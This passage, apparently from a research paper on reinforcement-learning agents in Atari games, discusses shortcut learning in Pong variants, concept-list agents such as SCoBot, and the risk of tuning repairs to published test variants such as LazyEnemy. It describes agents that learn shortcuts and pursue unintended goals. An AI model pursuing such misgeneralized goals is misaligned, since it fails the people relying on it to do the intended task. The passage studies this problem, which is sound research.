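A short concept list such as the pruned SCoBot's makes the inference safer, because a person can consider how each remaining cue might mislead the agent, but it does not rule out every fault. The software by Blüml and colleagues includes Pong variants in which the ball drifts up, down, left or right. An agent that uses the correct ball position could still fail there if it had learned to expect a straight path. It is debatable whether this expectation is a shortcut, since human players share it, but it would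 limit how far the repair generalizes.

Policies that play from the screen have no such list, and the search for shortcuts depends on which variants people think to build. An undiscovered shortcut has no variant designed to expose it, so existing tests tend to cover faults people already know about.

Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent trained only on the original game is probably pursuing the intended goal if it can solve enough variants. They also warn that developers may start to fit their agents to the published variants. This risk is especially large for repairs, because the person making the edit usually has a failed variant in mind. If that person tries several edits and keeps the one that scores best on LazyEnemy, the final LazyEnemy score will be too optimistic. A score on a variant that played no part in choosing the edit would be better evidence. For Pong, this could be the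 version with random opponent movement, as long as nobody looks at its results until the edit is final.
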